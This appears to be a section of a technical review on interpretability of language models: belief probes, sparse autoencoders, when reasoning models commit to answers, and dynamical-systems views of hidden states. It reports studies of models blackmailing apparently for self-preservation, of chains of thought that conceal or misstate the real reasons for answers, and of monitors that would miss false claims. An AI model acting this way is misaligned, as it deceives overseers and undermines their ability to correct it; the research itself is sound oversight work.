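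The researchers steered the model with a different direction, fitted just before the answer. With no earlier text, steering made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, it made "no" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, the effect stayed roughly the same throughout. Testing a steering vector in one long conversation therefore does not guarantee that it will have the same effect in another.

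### Did a belief change?

The model's beliefs did change in the operational sense of the first section, because its answers changed. The dispute is over whether the hidden states also show that the model had revised its assessment of the facts, that it was speaking for a character with different views, or only that the probe's direction had come to mean something else.

The argument that Gemma's beliefs changed rests on how selective the effect was. Gemma kept 95% of the general facts and reversed its answers on the one topic the conversation had argued about, as one would expect of someone who had been persuaded. On opposite day, by contrast, it started answering everything wrongly. The readings reversed along with the answers and stayed reversed through the later layers, so the change was more than a last-minute adjustment of the output.

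Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model was playing a role. A revised assessment of the facts should not reverse whenever the speaker changes, or depend much on whether the same kind of claim appears in a conversation or a labelled story. The weights stayed fixed, so the conversation cannot have removed facts from them. Replayed conversations had the same effect as live ones, which fits role-play but does not count against persuasion, since a text can persuade a reader even if somebody else wrote it.

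The two explanations overlap. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the model infers a latent concept, and the speaker's character can be such a concept. The conversation could reverse the model's answers about chakras by changing its belief about who is speaking, without changing its information about chakras. Researchers could distinguish this from a real loss of confidence in the facts by searching for the original answer elsewhere in the hidden states after the flip. If the correct answer were still there, the change would be in the model's belief about the speaker.

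There is also good reason to doubt that the measured direction represents truth. The first version of the probe tracked the expected answer instead of the true one, and training on opposite day corrected only that error. The direction might now represent "what this speaker would affirm", which matches the truth for general science. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labelled answers. After long conversations, the directions it found often did worse than chance even on general facts.

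A change of location, like the one Matsutani and colleagues found for grids, cannot fully explain the results. If information about chakras had only moved to other directions, the old probe's output should have been noise, with a margin near zero. Instead, its values were clearly reversed, and it still worked on general facts at the same point in the conversation. Role-play, together with a probe that partly measures what the speaker would affirm, explains more of the results than a change in the model's assessment of the facts does.

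Lampinen and colleagues note several limits to their evidence. They studied only a few conversations and concepts. They read the hidden states after the answer, so they could not test whether those states cause the answer, and their steering experiments used a different position in the text. Asking the question may itself prompt the model to take up a role. They also did not establish how the network produces the change. A later section covers whether real conversations gradually pull a model into such roles.

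### Tools that assume fixed features

A monitor that checks whether a model "believes" its own statements would have passed the false claims about chakras, because the probe placed them on the true side. The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split hidden states into features they can interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary D of directions and describes the hidden state x(t) at position t as a sum of a few of them, with strengths z(t). Training minimises

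Σₜ [ ‖x(t) − D z(t)‖² + λR(z(t)) ]

where R is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out what this formula takes for granted. The penalty adds up position by position, with no term that connects one position to another. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to a prior under which the features at each position are independent of those before, and under which about the same number of features is active everywhere in a text.

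Neither assumption holds for language models. On ordinary text, Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states grew steadily with position, and that the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current hidden state. When the true number of dimensions exceeds the number of features the autoencoder is allowed to use, it has to describe neighbouring points on a smooth curve with different sets of features, so its description no longer shows the curve.

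Their remedy, temporal feature analysis, splits each hidden state into two parts:

x(t) = x_predictable(t) + x_new(t)

An attention step estimates the predictable part from earlier hidden states, and a sparse autoencoder describes the rest. Lubana and colleagues trained this model on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, and it reconstructed them about as well as standard autoencoders. They then separated the hidden states into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how similar each description was to these components, on a scale from 0 to 1.

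| Description | Similarity to the slow component | Similarity to the fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoders | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard autoencoders therefore mainly describe what changes from word to word. In 50 short stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable part was similar for words from the same event and much less similar across events. Standard autoencoders tended to group words by their form, such as putting every "and" together. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while the standard features followed the misleading one.

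A slow component is a natural place to look for a change of topic or role, and a monitor could use it to detect when a conversation has moved away from the conditions under which someone tested a probe. But the method assumes that the new, fast-changing part is independent from one position to the next, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. It also describes both parts with the same fixed dictionary, so if a direction means "true" at the start of a conversation and "what this character would say" at the end, separating the slow part from the fast one does not show which meaning applies.

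## When does a reasoning model settle on its answer, and when does it change its mind?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The model processes this text like any other context, so its own writing becomes new experience. If it writes "so the director must be Berg", its later hidden states depend on that sentence whether or not it is true. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, a transformer can gain from reading its own conclusions, because writing them down lets it compute in more sequential steps than its layers allow in a single pass.

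### Three ways to follow an answer as it forms

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), answering four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that take several steps of reasoning. They cut off each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from the part before the cut.

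They made this prediction in three ways. In forced answering, they inserted a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer, and compared the probabilities of the four letters. They also gave the text to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acted as a monitor and named the option the first model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. The third method, an attention probe, reads the hidden states h(1), …, h(t) at one layer. In its simplest form it computes

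w(s) = exp(q · h(s)) / Σᵣ exp(q · h(r)),  scores = U Σₛ w(s) h(s)

Training sets q, which determines how much each position counts, and U, which turns the weighted average into a score for each option.

On R1's MMLU answers, the attention probe predicted the final choice 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe that saw one token at a time was right 32% of the time, barely above chance. Most hidden states mainly serve to predict the next word, so any given token need not encode the answer. The answer can be stored at a few earlier positions and retrieved by attention when needed, like the first letter in the earlier example of ACA and BCB. A single-token probe can still succeed if researchers know which positions hold the answer.

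### Easy questions, early answers

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the model's final choice well from the first steps, while the monitor matched them only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the answer is already available inside the network while the text continues as if the question were open. On GPQA, all three methods predicted poorly at first and improved together, which the researchers regard as a sign of genuine reasoning.

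They measured the difference by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and averaging the gap between the slopes. A gap near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the network forms it.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
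| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the harder test was about half its gap on the easier one. The monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" when in doubt, which probably widened the gaps, but its instructions were the same on both tests.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In smaller models derived from R1, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% at 1.5 billion weights to 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1 itself. Larger models probably store more of the required facts in their weights and so need less reasoning to find them.

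A model may have an answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict five small instruction-tuned models' final answers to two-choice questions from their internal states at the last token before the reasoning. On three tasks, the probe ranked a question the model later answered "yes" above one it later answered "no" more than 90% of the time for nearly all models. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most, it did so only 69 to 88% of the time.

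Steering along the probe's direction flipped many answers, and the models sometimes invented premises to fit the new answer, as when one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, the steering continued through the final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly instead of changing an early decision. It also had little success in the one reasoning model tested. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

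If the answer is available early, the system can stop reasoning and save computation. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. The trade-off depends on how confident the probe must be before the system stops. For R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

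### The sentence that decides

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three smaller reasoning models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Confidence usually jumped at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, the model often gave another answer with some confidence and then dropped it.

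The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in many of Gemma 4's chains of thought, and after 43 to 68% in those of gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. But they excluded problems that a model could solve without reasoning, where early answers are most likely.

They also tested whether the text after the boundary still matters. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left the final answer unchanged in 95% of runs, compared with only 61% when they changed the same share before it. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because the runs with early changes stopped at the boundary and gave the model no later text in which to repair the errors. When they changed half of the later numbers, 28% of answers changed, so the later text still has some influence.

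Forced answering reveals what a model would answer if interrupted, which may not be the answer it is on course to reach. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the second quantity by letting the model continue. From each sentence S in a chain of thought, they generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that started without it, and from the latter they used those that began with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of S is the divergence between the two distributions of final answers a:

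importance(S) = Σₐ p(a | S replaced) log [p(a | S replaced) / p(a | S kept)]

If there are two possible answers and the right one appears in 90% of runs with S but 50% without it, the importance of S is 0.51. It would be zero if replacing S did not change how often each answer appears.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which at first led the model towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, after which its continuations were much more likely to reach 19. Forced answering did not reveal this turning point, because the model still answered wrongly when interrupted, not having done the calculation yet. A plan can therefore largely determine an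 answer before the model can give it.

Across 20 chains of thought from one 14-billion-parameter model, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had more influence than calculations. Calculations had ranked highest under forced answering. Both rankings can be right, since a calculation produces the answer but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

Replacing a sentence only once can underestimate its effect, because models often write the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared. In a scenario where models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. A model's stated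 motive may therefore have little effect on what it does.

Some steps in a chain of thought contribute little to the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored each step's causal effect on the answer in eleven models. In Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights, over 30% of the steps on mathematics problems had almost no effect. Removing the least influential half of the steps largely preserved performance.

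### What "wait" marks

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues asked whether such moments reflect a real shift in the answer. They had the monitor mark every backtrack, realisation and reconsideration, and called a chain of thought highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. In R1's MMLU answers, the marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in highly confident chains and 4.5% in the others. The figures for GPT-OSS were 5.3% and 9.6%. The paper's abstract describes these moments as occurring "almost exclusively" where beliefs shift, which is a much stronger claim than a roughly twofold difference supports.

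The link is even weaker for individual steps. The researchers looked for a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer within ten steps of a marked moment. In R1's MMLU answers, reconsiderations were twice as likely after such a shift as at other times, but not in its GPQA answers. In GPT-OSS, shifts sometimes predicted marked moments and marked moments sometimes predicted shifts, depending on the test and the width of the window. The word "wait" is therefore a sign that the model finds a question difficult, but it does not reliably show when the model changes its mind.

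The word "wait" also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before the jump in the answer's probability, when the model is exploring alternatives, from uses after it, when the model is checking a result it already has. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found features in the hidden states just before "wait" that make the word more or less likely. Manipulating these features led to different kinds of reasoning, such as starting again or double-checking, so the choice between these uses begins before the word appears.

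Reasoning models are not usually more accurate when they change strategy partway through their written reasoning. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined over a million chains of thought and found a change of strategy in 6.3%. In mathematics, the smallest model they tested was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it did not. Much of this gap arises because models change strategy more often on hard problems. Among attempts at the same problem, the gap was about 8 percentage points, and even that may be because models change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. When the researchers prompted the model to reconsider and try again, its accuracy rose from 32% to 41%.

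Results differ when researchers track the model's answer instead of its words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their hidden states without writing text. It counted a reversal only if one answer led for at least three steps and another later led for at least three. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. These models seem to start with a superficial match and then correct it.

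### When a document contradicts the model

In the studies discussed so far, the new material came from the model itself. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models a false claim from outside, using 200 questions about either very famous or very obscure subjects. In one condition, the conversation included the model's earlier answer, and the user then presented a source that contradicted it. In another, the model saw the same false claim but had to answer from its own knowledge. It explained its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

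In 71 cases, a model accepted the claim in one condition and rejected it in the other. The two explanations were still almost as similar on average (0.784) as pairs that reached the same answer (0.817), while random pairs scored 0.140. For example, the document called Tsutomu Seki a politician, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both times described a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and also taught guitar. It concluded in one explanation that there might be another Seki who was a politician, but rejected the claim in the other.

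Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the explanation shows what the model knows about the subject, while the actual reason for the decision barely appears. In his earlier work, the best predictor of the decision was how well known the subject was, and models followed documents more readily on obscure subjects. But the similarity score cannot prove that the arguments were the same, because it mainly detects shared content. Adding one "not" can reverse a conclusion without changing the score much. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, and this result is based on 12 cases.

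Stated confidence was somewhat more informative. On obscure subjects, models with lower confidence were more likely to follow the document, and models that had known the fact beforehand were more confident, though this second relationship was very weak (a correlation of 0.13). Some stated reasons were plainly false. Llama 4 Maverick once invented a village in Nebraska called The Hague. In up to 15% of the answers where it accepted the document's false statement, it claimed to know the statement independently of the document, or about 9% after a correction for false alarms.

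In models with a separate thinking stage, the private reasoning differed more between opposite decisions than the explanation shown to the user did, though mainly in Gemini. Private reasoning can also omit something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that adopted it without mentioning the professor. When they copied this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the wrong answer became steadily more likely as they copied more sentences. The hint had worked through many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the model had fewer second thoughts, writing "wait" 30% less often.

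### Can a readable answer still change?

A probe that predicts a model's final answer may instead be detecting the candidate answer the model is about to write. Just before a model writes "B", its hidden state must contain what it needs to write "B", even if it eventually chooses another answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two by training probes at positions where the model was about to name a wrong candidate. On an artificial reasoning task, a probe of Qwen3.5-4B identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance.

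This objection does not account for the early answers on MMLU. Han and colleagues applied an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues to Qwen3-8B and found the final answer much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. The probe beat a simple baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe usually predicted the model's answer rather than the correct one. The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and positions, so the researchers cannot tell which difference reversed the result.

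Even a probe that really reads the final answer gives only a forecast, which can turn out wrong as the reasoning continues. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* found that a model's preference among answers usually settled before the answer appeared in the text, partly because the model first had to fill in a required template. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that the answers models gave when asked directly kept changing and usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

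Cox and colleagues' results show most clearly that a model's answer can be predictable before it reasons and still change. In one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, their probes predicted the models' eventual answers before any reasoning, with ranking scores of at least 0.988 out of 1. But when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of the initially correct answers changed in every model.

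## Can the movement of hidden states be described as a dynamical system?

A probe that reads out a model's answer during reasoning captures only one aspect of its hidden state. The whole vector changes as the model processes and generates text, and several research groups have used tools from dynamical systems theory to look for simple rules behind this movement. Every neural network fits the theory's general equation, s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t)), where s is the state and x is the input, so the equation alone explains nothing. The question is whether a rule much simpler than the network can predict its next state.

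### Fixed points, attractors and chaos

A simple example is a state that is a single number and changes by the rule s(t+1) = s(t)². The values 0 and 1 are fixed points, because the rule leaves them unchanged. From 0.9, the state moves through 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 towards 0. From 1.1, it moves through 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14 and keeps growing. The point 0 is an attractor, because the state moves towards it from many starting values and returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin, the set of starting values that lead to it, is everything between −1 and 1. The point 1 is unstable, because any small disturbance moves the state away from it.

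Nobody can try every starting state in thousands of dimensions, so researchers test stability by linearisation. Close to a fixed point, a small deviation δ changes approximately as

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the derivatives of F at that point. Each eigenvalue of J is the factor by which deviations in one direction change at each step. If its size is below 1, they die out, and if it is above 1, they grow. In the example, J is the slope 2s, which is 0 at the first fixed point and 2 at the second.

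An attractor need not be a single point. Under the rule s(t+1) = 3.2 s(t)[1 − s(t)], almost every start between 0 and 1 leads to an endless alternation between 0.51 and 0.80, which is a simple limit cycle. With 4 in place of 3.2, the state almost never settles, and two nearly equal starts soon lead to quite different sequences. This is sensitivity to initial conditions. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures it as the average rate at which a very small gap grows:

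gap(t) ≈ gap(0) e^(λt)

If the gap between two nearby states grows from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ in 20 steps, λ is log(1,000) / 20, or about 0.35 per step. A negative λ means that nearby states approach each other. A deterministic system is chaotic if λ is positive while the state stays within bounds and never repeats itself.

### A line that stores evidence

These tools work best on recurrent networks, which apply the same rule at every step to a state of fixed size. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) credits Sussillo and Barak (2013) with showing that fixed points and linearisation can make a trained recurrent network understandable. Sussillo and Barak hold the input constant, search for states where ‖F(s, x) − s‖² is zero or very small, and linearise the network around each one. One of their networks had to remember the latest signal, up or down, on each of three input channels. It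 had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signals, and unstable points between them that shaped how an input switched the memory.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Their networks judged whether a review was favourable. The fixed points lay roughly along a line. A deviation along such a line neither grows nor fades, because its eigenvalue is close to 1, while deviations in other directions die out. A simplified version needs only two numbers, the position p along the line and the position q in some other direction:

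p(t+1) = p(t) + w(x(t)),  q(t+1) = 0.5 q(t) + u(x(t))

Suppose that "delicious" has w = 2, "slow" has w = −1, and neutral words have no effect on either number. After "The soup was delicious but the service was slow", p has risen by 1. Ten neutral words later, p is unchanged, while any effect on q has shrunk to a thousandth of its original size. A line attractor thus keeps a running total of the evidence, much as a Bayesian adds up log odds about a property that doesn't change. If the eigenvalue along the line were 0.99, half of the evidence would be gone after 69 words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism across several recurrent network designs and datasets.

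### Why transformers are harder to describe

As the example of ACA and BCB showed, the full state of a transformer includes both the newest hidden state and what earlier positions stored, because attention can use both. Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single hidden states were often noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning. They compare the transformer to a delay system, whose next state depends on a window of past states. This full state grows with every token, so it can't have a fixed point. Only a summary of it can settle, such as the views a model expresses in a long conversation, which the next section covers.

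Hidden states change from token to token and from layer to layer. To study change across tokens, we can track the newest token's hidden state at one layer, though input keeps arriving and random sampling adds noise to the text the model generates. To study change across layers, we can track one token through a single computation. Each layer has its own weights, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may change at the next. Looped models are closer to a textbook dynamical system because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) plots the hidden-state trajectories of several such models on school mathematics problems.

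A plot of hidden states is weak evidence that they follow a dynamical system, because any set of points has some shape. A dynamical description is useful if it predicts states that researchers did not use to fit it, and does so better than a simple baseline such as the average state. To show that it describes the network's own mechanism, researchers also have to change the hidden states and observe the effect it predicts.

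### Regimes in written reasoning

One way to keep the rule simple is to let it change from time to time. A switching dynamical system has a small number of regimes, each with its own linear rule:

z(t+1) = A_r z(t) + b_r + noise

P(next regime is j | present regime is i) = T(i, j)

Here z(t) is a compressed version of the hidden state at the end of sentence t, and r is the current regime, an unobserved cause as in hidden Markov models. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), an early study of this kind, collected about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps from eight models. Forty dimensions captured about half of the variance, so a description in those dimensions leaves out the other half.

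*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared four base models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with versions trained for reasoning. Its encoder learned to place neighbouring sentences from the same chain of thought close together. On average over four sets of problems, the probability of staying in the same regime rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in Llama-8B and from 0.74 to 0.79 in the 32-billion-parameter pair, but hardly changed in the other two. In all four pairs, however, the reasoning model's regimes followed one another in a less uniform pattern.

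Persistence was clearer when the researchers fixed the number of regimes at five and kept only school mathematics problems that both versions had solved. In the 14-billion-parameter pair, a regime lasted 8.7 sentences on average in the reasoning model and 2.9 in the base model, so accuracy can't explain the whole difference. The regimes also corresponded to recognisable activities. In the smallest reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the material dealing with uncertainty and 68% of the material checking earlier work.

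The natural baseline is a single linear rule with no regimes. On two sets of mathematics problems, switching between regimes raised R² by only 0.035 to 0.116 over this baseline. The gain was larger for the base model in all six comparisons, so regimes improve prediction least in the models they are supposed to distinguish. These gains may overstate how well the method forecasts, because its algorithm infers each sentence's regime from the whole chain, including later sentences. However, the gain became negative when the researchers shuffled the sentences, so it depends on their order. Among three of the four datasets, rules fitted to one dataset also beat the baseline on another.

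Harrasse and colleagues then intervened on two base models, pushing the hidden state every 20 tokens towards the regime most likely to come next in the corresponding reasoning model. They used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, the base models solved 22 to 60% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

The researchers regard this as causal evidence, but their baseline was zero by construction. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts on average, it has a 43% chance of failing all eight original attempts and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new ones. The model would therefore have solved some of the problems in new attempts without any pushes, and only a comparison with such attempts could show how much the pushes added.

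A practical test gives better support, because it compared two methods on the same problems. Harrasse and colleagues started four solutions, scored them mainly by their regimes after a quarter of the token budget, and continued the best one along with some fresh attempts. This beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 settings. The average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points, but many of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

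### Does a chain of thought behave chaotically?

Jaca and colleagues tested sensitivity by running the same prompt with tiny disturbances to its token vectors. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and always selected the most probable token, so that sampling could not cause any differences.

In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the gap between their hidden states sometimes shrank. When the runs later produced different tokens, the gap jumped. For example, suppose the two most likely next tokens are "so", with a probability of 0.301, and "but", with 0.299. A tiny disturbance can reverse their order, so that one run continues from "so" and the other from "but".

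Exponential curves fitted these jumps poorly, so the researchers could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent. They recommend instead counting the tokens before the two texts first differ. Choosing a token works like rounding, because it removes small differences until one changes which token is chosen. A chain of thought can therefore be very sensitive to small changes without being chaotic in the strict sense, which requires arbitrarily small gaps to grow exponentially. Unless two candidate tokens are exactly tied, a small enough disturbance changes no token in a text of finite length.

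The researchers also limited how many tokens back the model could attend. With a window of one token, the runs never separated. They separated almost at once with very small windows, never with medium ones, and after a delay with large ones. With medium windows, the disturbed prompt left the window before it had changed any token. This fits the claim that attention carries the disturbance forward, but the result for a window of one was certain in advance, because information can move between positions only through attention.

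Linearisation worked much better across layers. A disturbance grew in the first few layers, stayed large through the middle of the network and shrank near the end. Doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled the disturbance in the middle layers (a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 means exact proportion). The Jacobians of the attention and feed-forward blocks showed that both can amplify disturbances, while the normalisation steps between them counteract this. A formula using only the sizes of the weights and activations closely matched the feed-forward block's average amplification in most layers. The results across layers were similar in a second model, Phi-4-mini, so they are better supported than the results for whole chains of thought, which come from one small model.

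### Reasoning without words

Some models reason by feeding a hidden state back in as their next input instead of writing a token, which removes the jumps caused by choosing tokens. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods, CODI and COCONUT, on 8,792 school mathematics problems. Both models use GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, and take six hidden steps before answering. CODI learns by imitating a version of itself that writes out its reasoning, while COCONUT's training gradually replaces written steps with hidden ones.

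The researchers describe CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system. Their main evidence is a substitute for the Lyapunov exponent:

λ(t) = log [ ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖ ]

This compares two consecutive steps of one trajectory, whereas a Lyapunov exponent compares two trajectories. A state that takes steps of length 4, 2 and 1 gets a value of −0.69 for each pair of consecutive steps, even if neighbouring states are moving rapidly away from it. Six states also give only four such ratios, too few to establish where the trajectory would end up. CODI's consecutive steps mostly pointed in opposing directions and its states formed two clusters, so the states seem more likely to be alternating between the clusters than approaching one point.

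Duraipandian and colleagues also tested sensitivity directly by adding noise to the input and repeating the computation. In versions of both models trained with extra supervision of each hidden step, trajectories that led to wrong answers diverged more than those that led to right ones at the two lower noise levels. Sensitivity may therefore indicate an unreliable answer. Path length is less informative. In their discussion, the researchers associate shorter paths with correct answers in CODI, but their measurements show slightly longer paths for correct answers. They left interventions on the hidden steps to future work.

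### Movement as a sign of a correct answer

A description can also be useful without saying where the state will go. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, reduce the movement to one number per chain of thought. Let h(t, l) be the hidden state at token t and layer l. Their measure averages the following sum over all tokens:

Σₗ W(t, l) ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖,  with W(t, l) proportional to exp(‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖)

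The first distance measures how far the state moves across tokens, and the weight W depends on how far it moves across layers. The weights for each token sum to one. A layer that changes the state by five units more than another layer gets 148 times as much weight, so a few layers usually account for most of the result.

In reasoning models, correct chains of thought tended to score higher than wrong ones on Furuya and Tanimura's measure of movement, especially in mathematics and science. There was little or no difference in models without reasoning training. But wrong chains also tend to be longer, so Furuya and Tanimura compared their measure with a ranking by length alone, shortest first. The table shows how often each method ranked a correct chain above a wrong one, first for the measure of movement and then for length. Chance would give 0.50.

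| Model | MATH-500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.77 |

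Counting tokens works as well as or better than measuring movement in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and it requires no access to hidden states. Movement still provides some information beyond length, because in Qwen3-4B it separated correct from wrong answers even among chains of similar length.

Furuya and Tanimura also varied how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do. Turning on its thinking mode increased the movement. Giving it part of a solution reduced the movement for both correct and wrong answers. Fine-tuning it on the solutions steadily reduced the movement while accuracy rose slightly, so the measure does not simply track accuracy. These interventions changed the task or the weights, not the movement directly, so they don't show that more movement makes an answer more likely to be right.

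### Convergence or zigzag?

Two of these accounts seem to contradict each other. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) argues that a model's layers draw related prompts towards an attractor for their shared concept. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) finds that hidden states zigzag during reasoning instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors.

Chytas and Singh worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. Questions about the same fictional world had few words in common, but their hidden states were close together at layer 24. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19 and literature at layer 18. When the researchers passed the average state for Narnia through the model's output matrix, the leading tokens included "Aslan" and "Oxford". To explain the clusters, they fitted a rule of the form

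φ(v) = Mv + t

for each concept. They required M to shrink distances, and applied the rule repeatedly to carry the states from layer 0 to those at layer 24. Such a rule always has one fixed point, which attracts every starting state.

A good fit is weak evidence for this account. If M is zero, the rule maps every prompt to t, which can be the average of the cluster. A rule of this kind can therefore fit any tight cluster, whatever the layers do. A stricter test would be whether the fitted rule predicts where new prompts on the same subject land within the cluster better than the average does.

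The clusters are still useful. Chytas and Singh blocked a model's answer whenever its hidden state was close to the average for an author it was supposed to forget. On the hardest version of a standard test, the answers' overlap with the forbidden material fell from 97.7 to 19.5 on a 100-point scale, while general usefulness fell only from 62.7 to 61.3. But this method only requires different subjects to have separable hidden states, which clusters provide whether or not they are attractors.

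Anderson followed more than 25,000 chains of thought in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, covering law, science, code and mathematics. The step from one token to the next is the change in the last layer's hidden state, v(t) = h(t+1) − h(t). The cosine between consecutive steps is 1 for motion in a straight line and −1 for a complete reversal. Its average was between −0.42 and −0.40 in all eight combinations of subject and model size. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that it comes from attention and feed-forward blocks counteracting each other.

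Unrelated points would give nearly the same cosine between consecutive steps, because the shared state h(t+1) is added in the first step and subtracted in the second. If the states are independent with equal variance, the expected cosine in many dimensions is close to −0.50. If neighbouring states have a correlation of one sixth and more distant ones have none, it is close to −0.40. The constant may therefore reflect only a weak correlation between each token's final hidden state and the one before.

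*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that the direction of hidden-state movement barely persists from one word to the next at the layer used for prediction, and concludes that the model effectively computes each word afresh from the full context.

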